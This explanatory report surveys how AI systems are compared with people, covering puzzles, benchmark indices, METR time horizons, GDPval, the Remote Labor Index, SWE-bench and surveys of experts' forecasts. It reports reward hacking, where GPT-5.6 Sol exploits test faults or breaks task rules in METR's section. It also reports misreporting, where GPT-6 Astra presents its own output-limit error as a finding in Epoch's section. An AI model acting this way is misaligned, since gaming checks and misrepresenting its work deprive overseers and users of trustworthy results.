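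ARC Prize does not call GPT-6 Astra an AGI. When it launched ARC-AGI-3, it said that a perfect score would not prove AGI, and it points out that the games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most of life.

Melanie Mitchell's group at the Santa Fe Institute tested whether models solve the puzzles as people do. In *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning*, Beger, Yi and colleagues (2025) used ConceptARC, a set of 480 simpler puzzles, including the example with the top and bottom shapes, built around 16 concepts such as "above and below". They asked three models for the rule as well as the answer, then judged by hand whether each rule was the intended one. The models could write and run code, and received the grids either as pictures or, as is usual for ARC, as tables of numbers, each standing for a colour.

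| Solver | Accuracy with numbers | Accuracy with pictures | Correct answers based on an unintended or wrong rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 75.6% | 29.2% | 27% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 60.4% | 5.8% | 27% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 55.0% | 6.9% | 19% |
| People | Not tested | 73% | 7% |

The last column covers the models' answers with numbers and people's answers with pictures. Only o3 beat the human accuracy of 73%, and it did slightly better without code, at 77.1%. More than a quarter of its correct answers came with a rule that didn't capture the concept being tested. In one puzzle, the answer is the colour in the middle of a strip. Claude's rule was to find the rarest numbers, sort them and take the second smallest. This happened to give the right answer, but it depends on which number stands for which colour, and the puzzle's designers chose those numbers arbitrarily. On the puzzle with the shapes,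 Gemini also sorted by colour number, and its rule fitted every example but failed on the test grid.

The difference between o3 and people may be smaller than it looks in the table. For about 19% of people's correct answers, the rule they gave was unclear or they gave none. If all of those answers relied on unintended rules, the human figure would be 26%, almost the same as o3's. That is unlikely, but the true figure could well be above the reported 7%. People might also have used odd numerical shortcuts if they had seen tables of numbers instead of pictures, but nobody has tested this.

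With pictures, accuracy understated the models' ability. o3 stated the intended rule for 40% of the puzzles but produced the right grid for only 29%, often because it misjudged the grid's size. Beger and colleagues conclude that a score can overestimate or underestimate a model's ability. They tested models from 2025, and a newer model may use the intended rules more often. *PotARCin* (Beger, Yi and Mitchell, 2026) examines a more direct question: whether a model that has solved an ARC puzzle can reuse the rule in closely related ones.

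### Scores that rise together

Among language models, a score on one test predicts scores on others quite well, although the evidence so far suggests that one score is generally a poor guide to other abilities. On ARC Prize's leaderboard, all 13 releases that scored above 97% on ARC-AGI-1 got at least 89% on ARC-AGI-2, and none that scored below 90% on ARC-AGI-1 got more than 68%. Those two tests are closely related, but the pattern also holds across much more varied tests. In 2024 Yangjun Ruan, Chris Maddison and Tatsunori Hashimoto analysed the scores of dozens of publicly available models on standard tests of knowledge, reasoning and programming, and found that a single factor accounted for about 80% of the variation.

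Epoch AI relies on this pattern for its Capabilities Index, which Epoch AI calculates from 41 benchmarks. The method, from *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), gives each model a capability C, and each benchmark a difficulty D and a slope a. It then predicts the model's score as

1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D))).

A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. With a slope of 1, a model one unit above should score 73%, and with a slope of 3 it should score 95%. Steep benchmarks therefore saturate soon after models begin to make progress on them. A computer adjusts the capability, difficulty and slope values until the predictions are as close as possible to the real scores.

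Models tested on several benchmarks make it possible to compare models that have no benchmark in common. Suppose a model scores 80% on an old test and 20% on a new one, and both tests have a slope of 1. The model's capability is then 1.39 units above the old test's difficulty and 1.39 units below the new test's, so the new test is 2.77 units harder. A later model that scores 80% on the new test is 2.77 units more capable than the earlier one, even if it never took the old test. Epoch AI can therefore compare models from different years, although most of the older benchmarks are now too easy to be useful.

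The index is better evidence of which model is ahead than of how far ahead it is, because its units depend on the choice of formula. You could stretch one end of the scale and adjust the curves to match without changing the order of the models. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* compares the index with IQ, where the step from 85 to 100 is not really the same increase in intelligence as the step from 115 to 130.

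### What a common factor proves

The evidence for a common factor is that one capability score per model predicts results on many benchmarks well. This makes the index useful for estimating how a new language model will do on a test it hasn't taken. The existence of an index is not itself evidence of a common factor, because the calculation would give every model a capability score even if the benchmarks had nothing in common.

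A correlation between models' scores on different tasks does not show that a single ability produces them all. Psychologists have argued about the same question since 1904, when Charles Spearman found that children who did well in one school subject tended to do well in others, and proposed a general factor of intelligence. In 1916 Godfrey Thomson showed that the same pattern appears if people have many separate abilities and each test draws on a large selection of them, because any two tests will then share some abilities.

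Language models can also improve at many tasks at once because a newer model is usually built with more computing power and more training data in every subject. It can get better at both law and chemistry without either skill helping the other. Developers also watch the same well-known benchmarks and work on whatever their models do badly. Scores would therefore rise together even if no skill carried over to a task that nobody had prepared for, which was Chollet's original concern.

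The factor is also specific to the group of systems it was calculated from. In 2024, GPT-4o correctly answered about half the graduate science questions in GPQA Diamond but scored 5% on ARC-AGI-1. People answering GPQA questions outside their own field got about 22%, while crowd workers got 64% on the ARC puzzles. A single capability score can't describe both GPT-4o and these people, because under Epoch AI's formula whoever has the higher score should do better on every benchmark. A chess program fits even worse, because it is superhuman at one task and scores nothing on the rest.

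Models with similar scores on one benchmark can also differ widely on another. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6, both released in July 2026, scored two points apart on ARC-AGI-2, but on ARC-AGI-3 Claude Opus 5 scored 30% and GPT-5.6 scored 8%. The harness probably accounted for some of that gap.

### General-purpose models at the games table

Games can test breadth if the same system has to play several of them. In 2005 researchers at Stanford University started a competition in general game playing, in which programs received the rules of an unfamiliar game shortly before they had to play it, so no program could win by being good at chess alone. But the organisers had to write the rules in formal logic, and the programs could only play games.

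Language models can read a game's rules in English. In August 2025, Google DeepMind and Kaggle, Google's site for programming competitions, launched Game Arena to compare how well they play. Google's *Rethinking how we measure AI intelligence* recommends games as a test of planning and reasoning over many steps. The first event was a chess knockout between eight general-purpose models, with matches of up to four games, according to Take Take Take's *Kaggle Game Arena AI Exhibition Tournament*.

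OpenAI's o3 won the chess tournament, beating xAI's Grok 4 by 4–0 in the final. Former world champion Magnus Carlsen, commentating, rated o3's play at about 1200 and Grok 4's at about 800, the level of a beginner. Another entrant, Kimi K2, lost all four of its games because it kept making illegal moves. A free chess program on a phone would have beaten all of these models, though they could pass professional exams and answer graduate science questions. A person with those abilities who had read as much about chess would play far better than they did.

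In February 2026, *Advancing AI benchmarking with Game Arena* (Kelly, 2026) announced two more games, poker and Werewolf. In Werewolf, players talk to work out who is secretly a werewolf. Chess, poker and Werewolf reward quite different skills, so a common factor would predict that the same models do well at all three. At first they did, with Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash holding the top places in every ranking, according to The Decoder's *Gemini models dominate new AI rankings for strategic board games*. Google makes Gemini and also runs the platform, so it would be good to see the same result elsewhere. The rankings also only compare models with each other, not with good human players.

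### Moravec's paradox

In 1988 the roboticist Hans Moravec observed that it was fairly easy to make computers perform like adults on intelligence tests or at checkers, but difficult or impossible to give them a one-year-old's ability to see and move around. This is known as Moravec's paradox. He argued that evolution has been improving sight and movement for hundreds of millions of years, so people do these things without noticing how complicated they are. Abstract reasoning is much more recent, and people find it hard because they aren't very good at it, not necessarily because it takes much computation.

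If Moravec was right, people's sense of which tasks are difficult is a poor predictor of what a machine will be able to do next. Someone who can win a mathematics contest can also fold a shirt, but you can infer almost nothing about a machine's skill at one from its success at the other. ConceptARC provides an example that doesn't involve a robot. Without using computer code, o3 solved 77% of the puzzles when it received them as numbers but under 6% when it received them as pictures, the form people find easy.

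Moravec's paradox may seem more general than it is because people notice the surprising cases more than the unsurprising ones. Adding two small numbers, for example, is easy for both people and machines, and predicting the weather a year ahead is hard for both. Testing whether tasks that are easy for people are usually hard for machines would require comparing people and machines on a fair sample of tasks, and it isn't clear what a fair sample would be.

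The paradox has also been an unreliable guide to when machines will master a task. Evolution has had a long time to perfect the ability to recognise objects, yet machines matched a practised person at recognising them in ImageNet photographs in 2015, years before they could win a gold medal at the mathematical olympiad. The best model scored 0.5% on the games in ARC-AGI-3 when they were released, and GPT-6 Astra mastered them less than six months later.

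## How is AI compared with people at paid work?

Puzzles and exams are a poor guide to whether a model could do somebody's job, so since about 2023 researchers have increasingly tested models on work that people are paid to do, such as fixing a bug in a program, preparing a quote for medical equipment or animating a pair of earbuds. They run the model as an agent, so it can take many steps by itself, such as opening files, searching the web and running code, before it produces a result.

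Most work of this kind has no single right answer, so researchers need another way to judge whether a result is good enough. If the result is a computer program, they can run it to see whether it works. Otherwise, they can ask experts to compare the machine's work with a professional's, or to grade it against a rubric, a list of points that a good result must satisfy. Automatic checks are cheap and consistent but cover only what somebody thought to check. Human graders catch much more, but they are expensive and often disagree.

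### How METR measures a time horizon

In March 2025, METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, proposed measuring them by the length of the tasks they can complete, where length is the time a skilled person needs to do the task. Its chart of the results became famous. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* quotes a Google DeepMind engineer who called the benchmark "many people's first introduction" to the case for taking AI seriously.

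The method, which Kwa, Ziegler and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, introduced and METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* keeps up to date, has four steps:

1. Time people on the tasks. METR hires professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years' experience on average, and asks them to work as fast as they can. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the successful times. If one person takes an hour and another takes four, that is √(1 × 4) = 2 hours.
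2. Run the model on the same tasks, six times each. A program scores the results.
3. Fit a logistic curve, which falls smoothly from near 100% success on very short tasks to near 0% on very long ones.
4. Read off the task length at which the curve crosses 50%, and the length at which it crosses 80%. These are the model's 50% and 80% time horizons.

The curve can be written as

P = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^β),

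where P is the chance of success, t is the length of the task, h is the 50% horizon and β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. Suppose h is 2 hours and β is 1. The model should then succeed on 50% of 2-hour tasks, 20% of 8-hour tasks and 80% of 30-minute tasks, so its 80% horizon is 30 minutes.

The horizon measures the difficulty of tasks an AI can complete, not how long it can work without help, as people often assume. Agents usually finish the tasks several times faster than a person would. Success rates also vary among tasks of similar length, so a 50% horizon doesn't mean that an AI has a 50% chance on each one. METR put GPT-5's horizon at about 2 hours 17 minutes. Of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, the model always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

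METR (2026) re-estimated the horizons of 14 models in January, after enlarging its set of tasks from 170 to 228.

| Model | Released | 50% time horizon | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour | 32 minutes to 1 h 46 min |
| o3 | April 2025 | 2 h 1 min | 1 h 14 min to 3 h 21 min |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 h 34 min | 1 h 57 min to 8 h |
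| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5 h 20 min | 2 h 50 min to 12 h 9 min |

METR corrected a mistake in its calculations that March, so its later figures for these models differ somewhat.

The horizon has grown roughly exponentially. Over the whole period from 2019 it doubled about every seven months, but on the new tasks it doubled every 131 days among models released since 2023, and every 89 days among those released since 2024. A horizon of h that doubles every d months will be h × 2^(m/d) after m months. A 2-hour horizon that doubles every four months becomes 2 × 2³ = 16 hours after a year. If it doubled every seven months, it would reach only about 6.6 hours, so forecasts based on the chart depend heavily on which years the forecaster uses.

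In November 2026 METR published a new version with longer tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing The Information, reports that recent models, including GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon is doubling roughly every 3.6 months. This fits the earlier trend well, since at that rate Claude Opus 4.5's horizon of 5 h 20 min would have grown to about 37 hours in the ten months before GPT-6 Astra appeared.

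### How much the horizons can bear

METR has had trouble finding enough long tasks. Of the 228 in the January set, 31 take a person eight hours or more, but METR had timed people on only five of those, and the other times are estimates. In May 2026 it added a warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable, because when a model succeeds at nearly every task, there is very little data to show where its success rate would start to fall. Timing people on week-long tasks would help, but METR would have to pay several professionals for a week each to time a single task. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) wrote in the full title of the November update that AI capabilities "are getting harder to measure".

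The human times are uncertain even for shorter tasks, partly because METR averages only the successful attempts. Suppose two people finish a task in four hours and a third gives up after ten. The task counts as four hours long, the same as one that all three could finish in that time. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) calculates that allowing for failed attempts raises models' horizons by 28% to 47%. METR expects an error in the opposite direction, because its contractors have never seen the code before and so probably need longer than someone who does the same work every day.

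The doubling time is much more reliable than the horizons themselves. If every human time is twice what it should be, every horizon is too, but the growth rate from one model to the next stays the same. ErnestScribbler's doubling times changed by less than 10% in every variation of the analysis. METR may have given the hardest tasks to its best people, which could still distort the doubling time. Long tasks would then look shorter than they should, and the error would grow with the horizons.

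A steady doubling time also doesn't mean steady progress. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed results for 26 AI systems without assuming that tasks get harder for AI at a constant rate as they get longer. Between about 2 and 30 minutes, a task's length made hardly any difference to its difficulty. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. Much of the rise from GPT-4 to Claude 3.7 Sonnet took place in that easier range. Above 30 minutes, the relationship between length and difficulty is close to the one METR assumed, so the more recent doublings are easier to compare with one another.

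Cheating also makes a model's horizon harder to estimate. METR counts a run as cheating if the model exploits a fault in the test or breaks the task's rules instead of doing the task. When METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, it detected more cheating than in any other public model it had evaluated with the same software. The estimated horizon depended heavily on how METR scored the cheating runs.

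For questions about jobs, the most serious limitation is that the tasks are tidy. Each one comes with complete instructions and a clear test of success, and can be done without talking to anyone. METR compares its contractors to new employees or freelancers, who know nothing about the project beyond the instructions. A model with an eight-hour horizon therefore can't necessarily do what an experienced employee does in a day, even in software. METR found that agents did worse on messier tasks, and much worse when people judged the whole result instead of relying on an automatic check.

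The figures also don't carry over to other kinds of work. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) extended the method to areas such as self-driving and operating a computer through its screen, and found similar exponential growth but very different horizons. METR expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to differ by several orders of magnitude. The November update also included some tasks that call for judgement, such as scoring philosophical arguments, at which the models did worse than people, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

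Few employers would accept work that fails half the time. METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon because measuring it would take many more tasks, most of them very short. The formula gives a rough idea of how much the horizon shrinks as the required reliability rises. With β at 1, a model with a 50% horizon of 40 hours would have an 80% horizon of 10 hours and a 99% horizon of about 24 minutes.

### GDPval: would an expert prefer the machine's work?

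OpenAI published GDPval in September 2025 to cover a much wider range of jobs. It includes 44 occupations in which people do much of their work on a computer, drawn from the nine industries that contribute most to American GDP. Experts wrote 30 tasks for each occupation, or 1,320 in total, of which 220 are public. In one, an account manager at a medical equipment company prepares a quote that follows World Health Organization standards. In another, a supervisor at a firm of private investigators writes up an insurance claim from two field reports. A task takes a professional about seven hours on average.

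The human baseline is a finished piece of work by a professional. Experts compare it with the AI's version, without knowing which is which, and choose the better one or call it a tie. The usual score is the share of comparisons that the AI wins or ties. In the first results, Claude Opus 4.1 scored highest, with about 48%, and GPT-5 scored 39%. By February 2026 the best score was 74%, from GPT-5.2 Pro (Brand and Burnham, 2026, *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*). OpenAI reported 83% for GPT-5.4 the following month.

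GPT-5.2 Pro won 60% of its comparisons with professionals on these tasks, tied 14% and lost 26%. The headline figure of 74% counts ties as successes, which slightly overstates the model's lead. Without the ties, graders preferred its work 70% of the time, still well above the 50% that would mean equality.

Two human graders agreed on which work was better only about 70% of the time, according to Justified Posteriors, a podcast on the economics of AI. Choosing at random would produce agreement about half the time. Some of the disagreement must be a matter of taste. Brand and Burnham also point out that little is known about whether graders judged the work as a paying customer would or by superficial qualities such as neat formatting.

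A win rate also counts a slightly weaker report and a disaster as the same kind of loss. Catastrophic errors, such as insulting a customer or recommending fraud, caused 2.7% of the AI's losses. A model that lost half its comparisons would make an error like that about once in 74 tasks, or once every 15 working weeks at one task a day.

### The Remote Labor Index: would a client accept the project?

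A month after GDPval, the Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI released the Remote Labor Index, and its results were very different. The best agent, Manus, completed six of the 240 projects (2.5%) to an acceptable standard.

The projects are real jobs that clients had commissioned on Upwork, a website for hiring freelancers. One is to make a 3D model of a set of earbuds and five animations of their features, which took the freelancer 60 hours. Another is to arrange "Singin' in the Rain" for a particular group of instruments. On average, the freelancers reported spending 29 hours on a project and charged about $600. The agent gets the client's brief and files, and human judges compare its work with what the freelancer delivered. The "automation rate" is the share of projects on which they judge that a reasonable client would consider the AI's work at least as good.

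The best score was still about 4% in February 2026. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that by that summer Claude Fable 5 had reached 15.8%, Claude Opus 4.8 had reached 8.3% and GPT-5.5 had reached 6.3%.

| | GDPval | Remote Labor Index |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 1,320, written by experts | 240, from real freelance jobs |
| Typical product | Documents and spreadsheets | Designs, 3D models, video, audio |
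| Average human time | 7 hours | 29 hours |
| Best score at release (2025) | 48% | 2.5% |
| Best score, February 2026 | 74% | 4% |
| Later score | 83% (GPT-5.4, March 2026) | 15.8% (Claude Fable 5, mid-2026) |

The grading rules can't account for much of the gap, since in both tests the AI succeeds if a person judges its work to be as good as a professional's. The greater length of the freelance projects explains some of it. If a 29-hour project is treated as four 7-hour tasks in a row, each with a 74% chance of success, the chance of getting all four right is 0.74⁴, or about 30%, which is still far above 4%.

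APEX-Agents, another benchmark that Brand and Burnham describe, is also evidence against task length as the main explanation. Its 480 tasks in banking, consulting and corporate law take experts only about two hours each, yet the best score in February 2026 was 30%. Its designers refined the tasks to be hard for models and mixed the relevant files with duplicates and documents about other clients, whereas GDPval gives the model only the files it needs.

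Most of the remaining gap probably comes from what the models had to produce. GDPval mainly involves reading and writing text, which language models learn to do from the start, while nearly every project in the Remote Labor Index ends in something a client has to look at or listen to. The models' computers couldn't run popular design programs such as Photoshop, so the models had to use weaker free alternatives, and the first round of tests had a one-hour limit for projects that took people days. The 2.5% therefore partly reflected the set-up. The Center for AI Safety also gave the newer models better software, so the rise to 15.8% doesn't show how much the models themselves improved.

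Some of the failures had causes other than bad tools. The index's developers judged 46% of the failed projects to be below professional quality and 36% to be incomplete or in the wrong form. Clients mostly pay for complicated editing and for work that follows a precise brief with many steps. Scale AI found that agents were bad at both, though they were good at creating something from a simple prompt.

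Each test is a reasonable guide to its own sort of work but a poor guide to the work the other test covers. Neither includes a client who changes their mind, a colleague who has the missing information or an unwritten company policy. Brand and Burnham expect that even if AI scored perfectly, people would still plan the work, delegate it and check the results, much as programmers do with coding agents.

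Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) argue in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* that GDPval was wrong to choose occupations by share of GDP, because many ordinary tasks don't justify paying for the most advanced models. Their own benchmark has 206 tasks from fields where they expect those models to matter most, including chip design, biology and trading, and leaves out government and real estate. That selection makes sense for tracking the best models, but a civil servant would learn very little from it about their own job.

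### Software: from passing tests to acceptable code

Software was the first kind of professional work that researchers used to test AI on a large scale, because programmers had already written tests that could check the results. Whoever fixes a reported fault in a public software project usually adds tests to make sure it stays fixed. In 2023, researchers at Princeton University and elsewhere collected 2,294 such cases from 12 projects into a benchmark called SWE-bench. A model receives the report and the code as it was before the fix. Its change has to pass the tests that the original code failed, without breaking anything that worked. The best model at the time solved about 2% of the cases.

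Many of the problems were unfair, because the report was too vague or the tests were too strict. In 2024 OpenAI hired 93 software developers to check a large sample, and kept 500 problems as SWE-bench Verified. GPT-4o solved 33% of them. For the next year and a half, companies quoted their scores at almost every model launch, and by the end of 2025 the best score was about 81%.

In February 2026 OpenAI withdrew its support for the benchmark it had helped create. The projects are public, and leading models could reproduce details of the original repairs, which suggested contamination. OpenAI had also audited 138 problems that one of its models often failed and found faults in about 59% of them, typically tests that rejected correct solutions. For example, a test might call a new function by the name the original programmer chose, even though the problem description never mentioned that name.

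The 59% applies only to problems a model already had trouble solving, but that is still about 82 faulty problems, or 16% of the full 500. A model that had never seen the original repairs might therefore score no higher than about 84%, not far above the best scores of the time. Any score above that could reflect better memory of those repairs rather than more programming skill.

Passing even a fair test doesn't show that code is good enough to use. A project's maintainers decide which changes to merge into the official version, and they care about whether the code is readable, fits the rest of the project and leaves unrelated parts alone. In a study METR published in March 2026, maintainers reviewed AI-written changes that had passed the SWE-bench Verified tests and would have rejected roughly half. They also rejected about a third of the human-written changes that the projects had actually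 merged, so people wouldn't get a perfect score either.

Cognition, which makes a coding agent, built its benchmark FrontierCode around whether a maintainer would accept a code change. In June 2026 Claude Fable 5 scored 29.3% on the hardest part of the first version, ahead of Claude Opus 4.8 with 13.4% and GPT-5.5 with 5.7%, according to Vellum's *Claude Fable 5 & Claude Mythos 5 Benchmarks Explained*. On 27 October Cognition launched FrontierCode 2.0, which grades each change on whether a maintainer would merge it. Claude Fable 5.2 scored 49.1% on it, the best score in Anthropic's comparison, according to the company's November announcement of the model. The two versions are different tests, so the rise from 29.3% to 49.1% does not measure progress.

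A model that could pass almost any programming exam thus produces acceptable changes to difficult projects about half the time. It is hard to tell how far this is from human level without knowing how often a good programmer new to the project would succeed.

Other tests confirm that the best model overall isn't necessarily the best programmer. Lee reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 164 on the software part of Epoch AI's index, below Claude Fable 5.1's 167, although GPT-6 Astra set a record of 170 in mathematics. Kan and colleagues rank its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, first on GDPx overall but call it bad at software engineering.

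### Epoch AI tries to automate its own staff

An organisation can avoid many of these problems by testing models on its own work, because it already knows what "good enough" means there. In February 2026, Epoch AI researcher Anson Ho tried this with his own job, and the AI failed every task (*How close is AI to taking my job?*, Epoch AI, 2026).

Epoch AI then extended the experiment to other jobs in the organisation, including graphic design, data analysis and planning research. Staff graded six models by hand, using rubrics based on what they would expect of a colleague. A score of 100% would mean that Epoch AI could safely hand the task over to the model. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026), published in October, covers the first round, in which Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra tied for first with an average of 65%.

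As Hong and colleagues explain, this doesn't mean that the models could do 65% of the job. They may have met the easier items on the rubric and missed the ones that mattered. For instance, GPT-6 Astra ran a small experiment on other AI models but set the limit on their output length too low, so 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then presented these failures as an important finding about the models, so a reader who trusted the report would have been worse off than with no report. Claude Fable 5.1 was asked for a chart in Epoch AI's style and produced one so crowded that it was hard to read, while the human designer's chart was simple.

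The second round tested six newer models. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported in November that none of them met the employee standard on any task. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, though the two are roughly level on Epoch AI's index of benchmarks. But two Claude models reached the level Epoch AI would expect of a contractor on one task, analysing a data centre. In research, the models tended to reuse existing ideas, settle for their first attempt and struggle to pick out the main findings.

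The models also preferred their own output to better work by people. This is a problem for benchmarks that use a model as the grader to save money, such as APEX-Agents, although its factual rubric leaves less room for preference.

Epoch AI is one small research organisation, and its staff were grading a system that might replace them, so the exact percentages don't deserve much weight. The examples are more convincing, because anyone can see what is wrong when an AI presents its own error as a discovery.

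No model met the standard on any task, but Epoch AI had dropped one task, making basic charts, because Claude Fable 5.1 could usually produce an acceptable chart at the first attempt. Epoch AI now partly automates that work. Steve Newman's objection to counting open requests on software projects applies here too, because models will always fail a test that keeps only the tasks they can't yet do.

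## How well did experts predict when milestones would fall?

Herbert Simon's forecast for chess was 30 years too early and Rémi Coulom's for Go was about eight years too late, but these were single forecasts by individuals. Surveys are a fairer test of expert judgement because they collect many researchers' forecasts for many tasks. The best-known series of surveys began in May 2016, two months after AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol. For *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), Grace, Salvatier and colleagues contacted 1,634 researchers who had published at two leading machine learning conferences in 2015, and 352 replied.

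AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2016) covered 32 tasks, from folding laundry to writing a bestselling novel. Each respondent received four tasks at random and estimated when each would be "feasible", meaning that one of the best-resourced labs could do it in less than a year if it chose to. Respondents therefore didn't have to guess what labs would want to do, but the forecasts are harder to check because nobody can be sure whether a lab could have done something it never tried.

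Respondents gave three estimates for each task, such as the years by which they thought it had a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of being feasible. Grace and colleagues fitted a smooth curve to each person's estimates and averaged the curves. If half the respondents gave a task an 80% chance by 2030 and the other half gave it 20%, the average would be 50%, so 2030 would be the group's median forecast.

The method used to average experts' forecasts can move a predicted date by years. In *Forecasting AI Progress*, Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues (2022) reanalysed the 2016 answers by taking the median of each setting across the experts' forecast curves and building a single curve from those medians. This moved the predicted date for AI beating professional testers at every Atari game from 2025 to late 2033.

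Zhang and colleagues also collected forecasts from 296 researchers in late 2019. They asked when a task would be achieved and made public, which is easier to check than feasibility. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues report two more survey rounds in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, with 738 respondents in 2022 and 2,778 in 2023. The 2023 list had 39 tasks, including new ones like building a website that takes payments and installing the wiring in a house. AI Impacts' *FAQ* mentions another round in 2024, with results still to come.

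### Every task or every job

The surveys also included two questions about AI as a whole. One was about high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), defined as the point when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The other was about "full automation of labour", the point when people could build machines to carry out any occupation better and more cheaply than human workers. Both definitions exclude work where being human is an advantage in itself, such as serving on a jury. They concern what machines could do, whether or not employers would use them.

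| Survey | Respondents | Even chance of HLMI | Even chance of full automation of labour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 2138 |
| 2019 | 296 | 2060 | Not reported |
| 2022 | 738 | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 |

Respondents in 2019 gave almost the same date for HLMI as those in 2016, even though the 2019 definition was easier to meet. It required machines to beat the median paid worker at more than 90% of economically relevant tasks.

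Respondents expected full automation of jobs between 69 and 104 years later than high-level machine intelligence (HLMI). The two dates should be close together, and full automation should come first if anything, because a job is made up of tasks and a machine that could do every task could do every job. Different people answered the two questions, but the researchers assigned them at random, so the wording or order of the questions must have caused most of the gap.

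Some of the 2016 answers were odd. The median respondent asked about HLMI gave it an even chance within 40 years, while the median respondent asked about the job of AI researcher gave the same chance within 50. These answers imply that machines would be able to do everything ten years before they could do AI research, the respondents' own job. Among people asked for the chance within 20 years, the median answer was 10% for HLMI and 0.01% for full automation.

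Grace and colleagues do not know what causes the gap between the HLMI and full automation dates. Only people asked about HLMI were told to assume that science would continue without major disruption. Those asked about full automation first gave dates for truck drivers, surgeons, shop assistants and AI researchers, then thought of an occupation that might be among the last to be automated. Perhaps picturing a surgeon at work reminds people of difficulties they overlook when they think about "every task". That would make the later dates better considered, but not necessarily more accurate.

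Forecasts also depend on whether people are asked for a date or a probability. In 2016, people asked when there would be a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence typically said in 40 years, but those asked how likely it was within 40 years typically said 30%. In 2023, the 50% date was 17 years away for people asked for dates and 34 years away for those asked for probabilities. The published figures combine both groups because nobody knows which way of asking gets more accurate answers.

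Forecasts of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) can shift quickly too. Between the summer of 2022 and October 2023, the predicted date for HLMI moved 13 years earlier, and the one for full automation moved 48 years earlier. OpenAI released ChatGPT in between. It makes sense to change a forecast after a surprise, but changes this large suggest that the earlier dates were based on little evidence.

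Another possible problem, according to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), is that surveys of AI researchers may attract people who are optimistic about the field. Only 15% of those contacted in 2023 replied. But few respondents seem to have had a special interest in the subject, since just 7.6% said they had thought "a great deal" about when HLMI would arrive. The survey may also underrepresent people working in industry, who were only 61% as common among respondents as among a sample of those who didn't reply. Industry researchers are more likely to have seen a company's newest models before the public does.

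### What happened to the 2016 tasks

Nobody can score the HLMI forecasts yet, but the 2016 survey is ten and a half years old, so many of its shorter-term forecasts can now be checked. The table gives the median forecast for 13 of the 32 tasks, counted from mid-2016. The verdicts dated February 2023 are from Levermore (2023), of the research organisation Rethink Priorities, who assessed all 32 tasks.

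| Task | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Beat the best players at new levels of the video game Angry Birds | 3 years (2019) | Not met by February 2023 |
| Play poker well enough to win the World Series of Poker | 3.6 years (2020) | Met in 2019 (Pluribus) |
| Fold laundry as well and as fast as a typical clothes shop employee | 5.6 years (2022) | Not met by February 2023; slower robots since |
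| Beat the best StarCraft II players half the time, from video of the screen | 6 years (2022) | Not met by February 2023; AlphaStar had ranked above 99.8% of players in 2019 |
| Write simple algorithms in clear Python code | 8.2 years (2024) | Met by February 2023 |
| Outperform professional testers on all Atari games | 8.8 years (2025) | Met in 2020, on a standard set of 57 games (Agent57) |
| Write a school history essay that gets high grades | 9.6 years (2026) | Very probably met in 2023 (GPT-4) |
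| Compose and produce a song good enough for the US Top 40 | 11.4 years (2027) | Not met by February 2023; unclear since |
| Beat the fastest runners over 5 km of city streets with a two-legged robot | 11.8 years (2028) | Met in all but name in April 2026 |
| Beat the best Go players after only as many games as they have played | 17.6 years (2034) | Not met by February 2023 |
| Write a New York Times bestseller | 33 years (2049) | Not met by February 2023; unclear since |
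| Match the best entrants in the Putnam mathematics contest | 33.8 years (2050) | Met by December 2025 |
| Routinely prove theorems worthy of top journals, and choose which to prove | 43.4 years (2059) | Proofs by October 2026; choice of theorems largely untested |

The researchers predicted the order of the milestones poorly. Of the four tasks in the table with the shortest forecasts, AI met only poker on time. The Putnam and the theorems had the two longest forecasts on the full list, and AI has already met one and much of the other.

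### A race, a shirt and a song

The race is a good example of a result that doesn't quite match the wording of the question. In April 2026 a humanoid robot made by Honor, a Chinese phone company, won a half-marathon for robots in Beijing in 50 minutes and 26 seconds. The human record is 57:20, according to Xinhua's *Humanoid robot beats men's 100m world record in Beijing* (2026). A half-marathon is 21.0975 km, so the robot's average time for each 5 km was

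50:26 × 5 / 21.0975 ≈ 11:57.

The Ugandan runner Joshua Cheptegei set the 5 km track record of 12:35 in 2020. The robot therefore kept a faster pace for more than four times the distance.

The race was 21 km rather than 5 km, and although humans raced alongside, the robots did not compete directly against the world's fastest people. But a robot that can hold this pace for 21 km could almost certainly hold it for 5 km, so it seems fair to count the milestone as met, about two years ahead of the median forecast.

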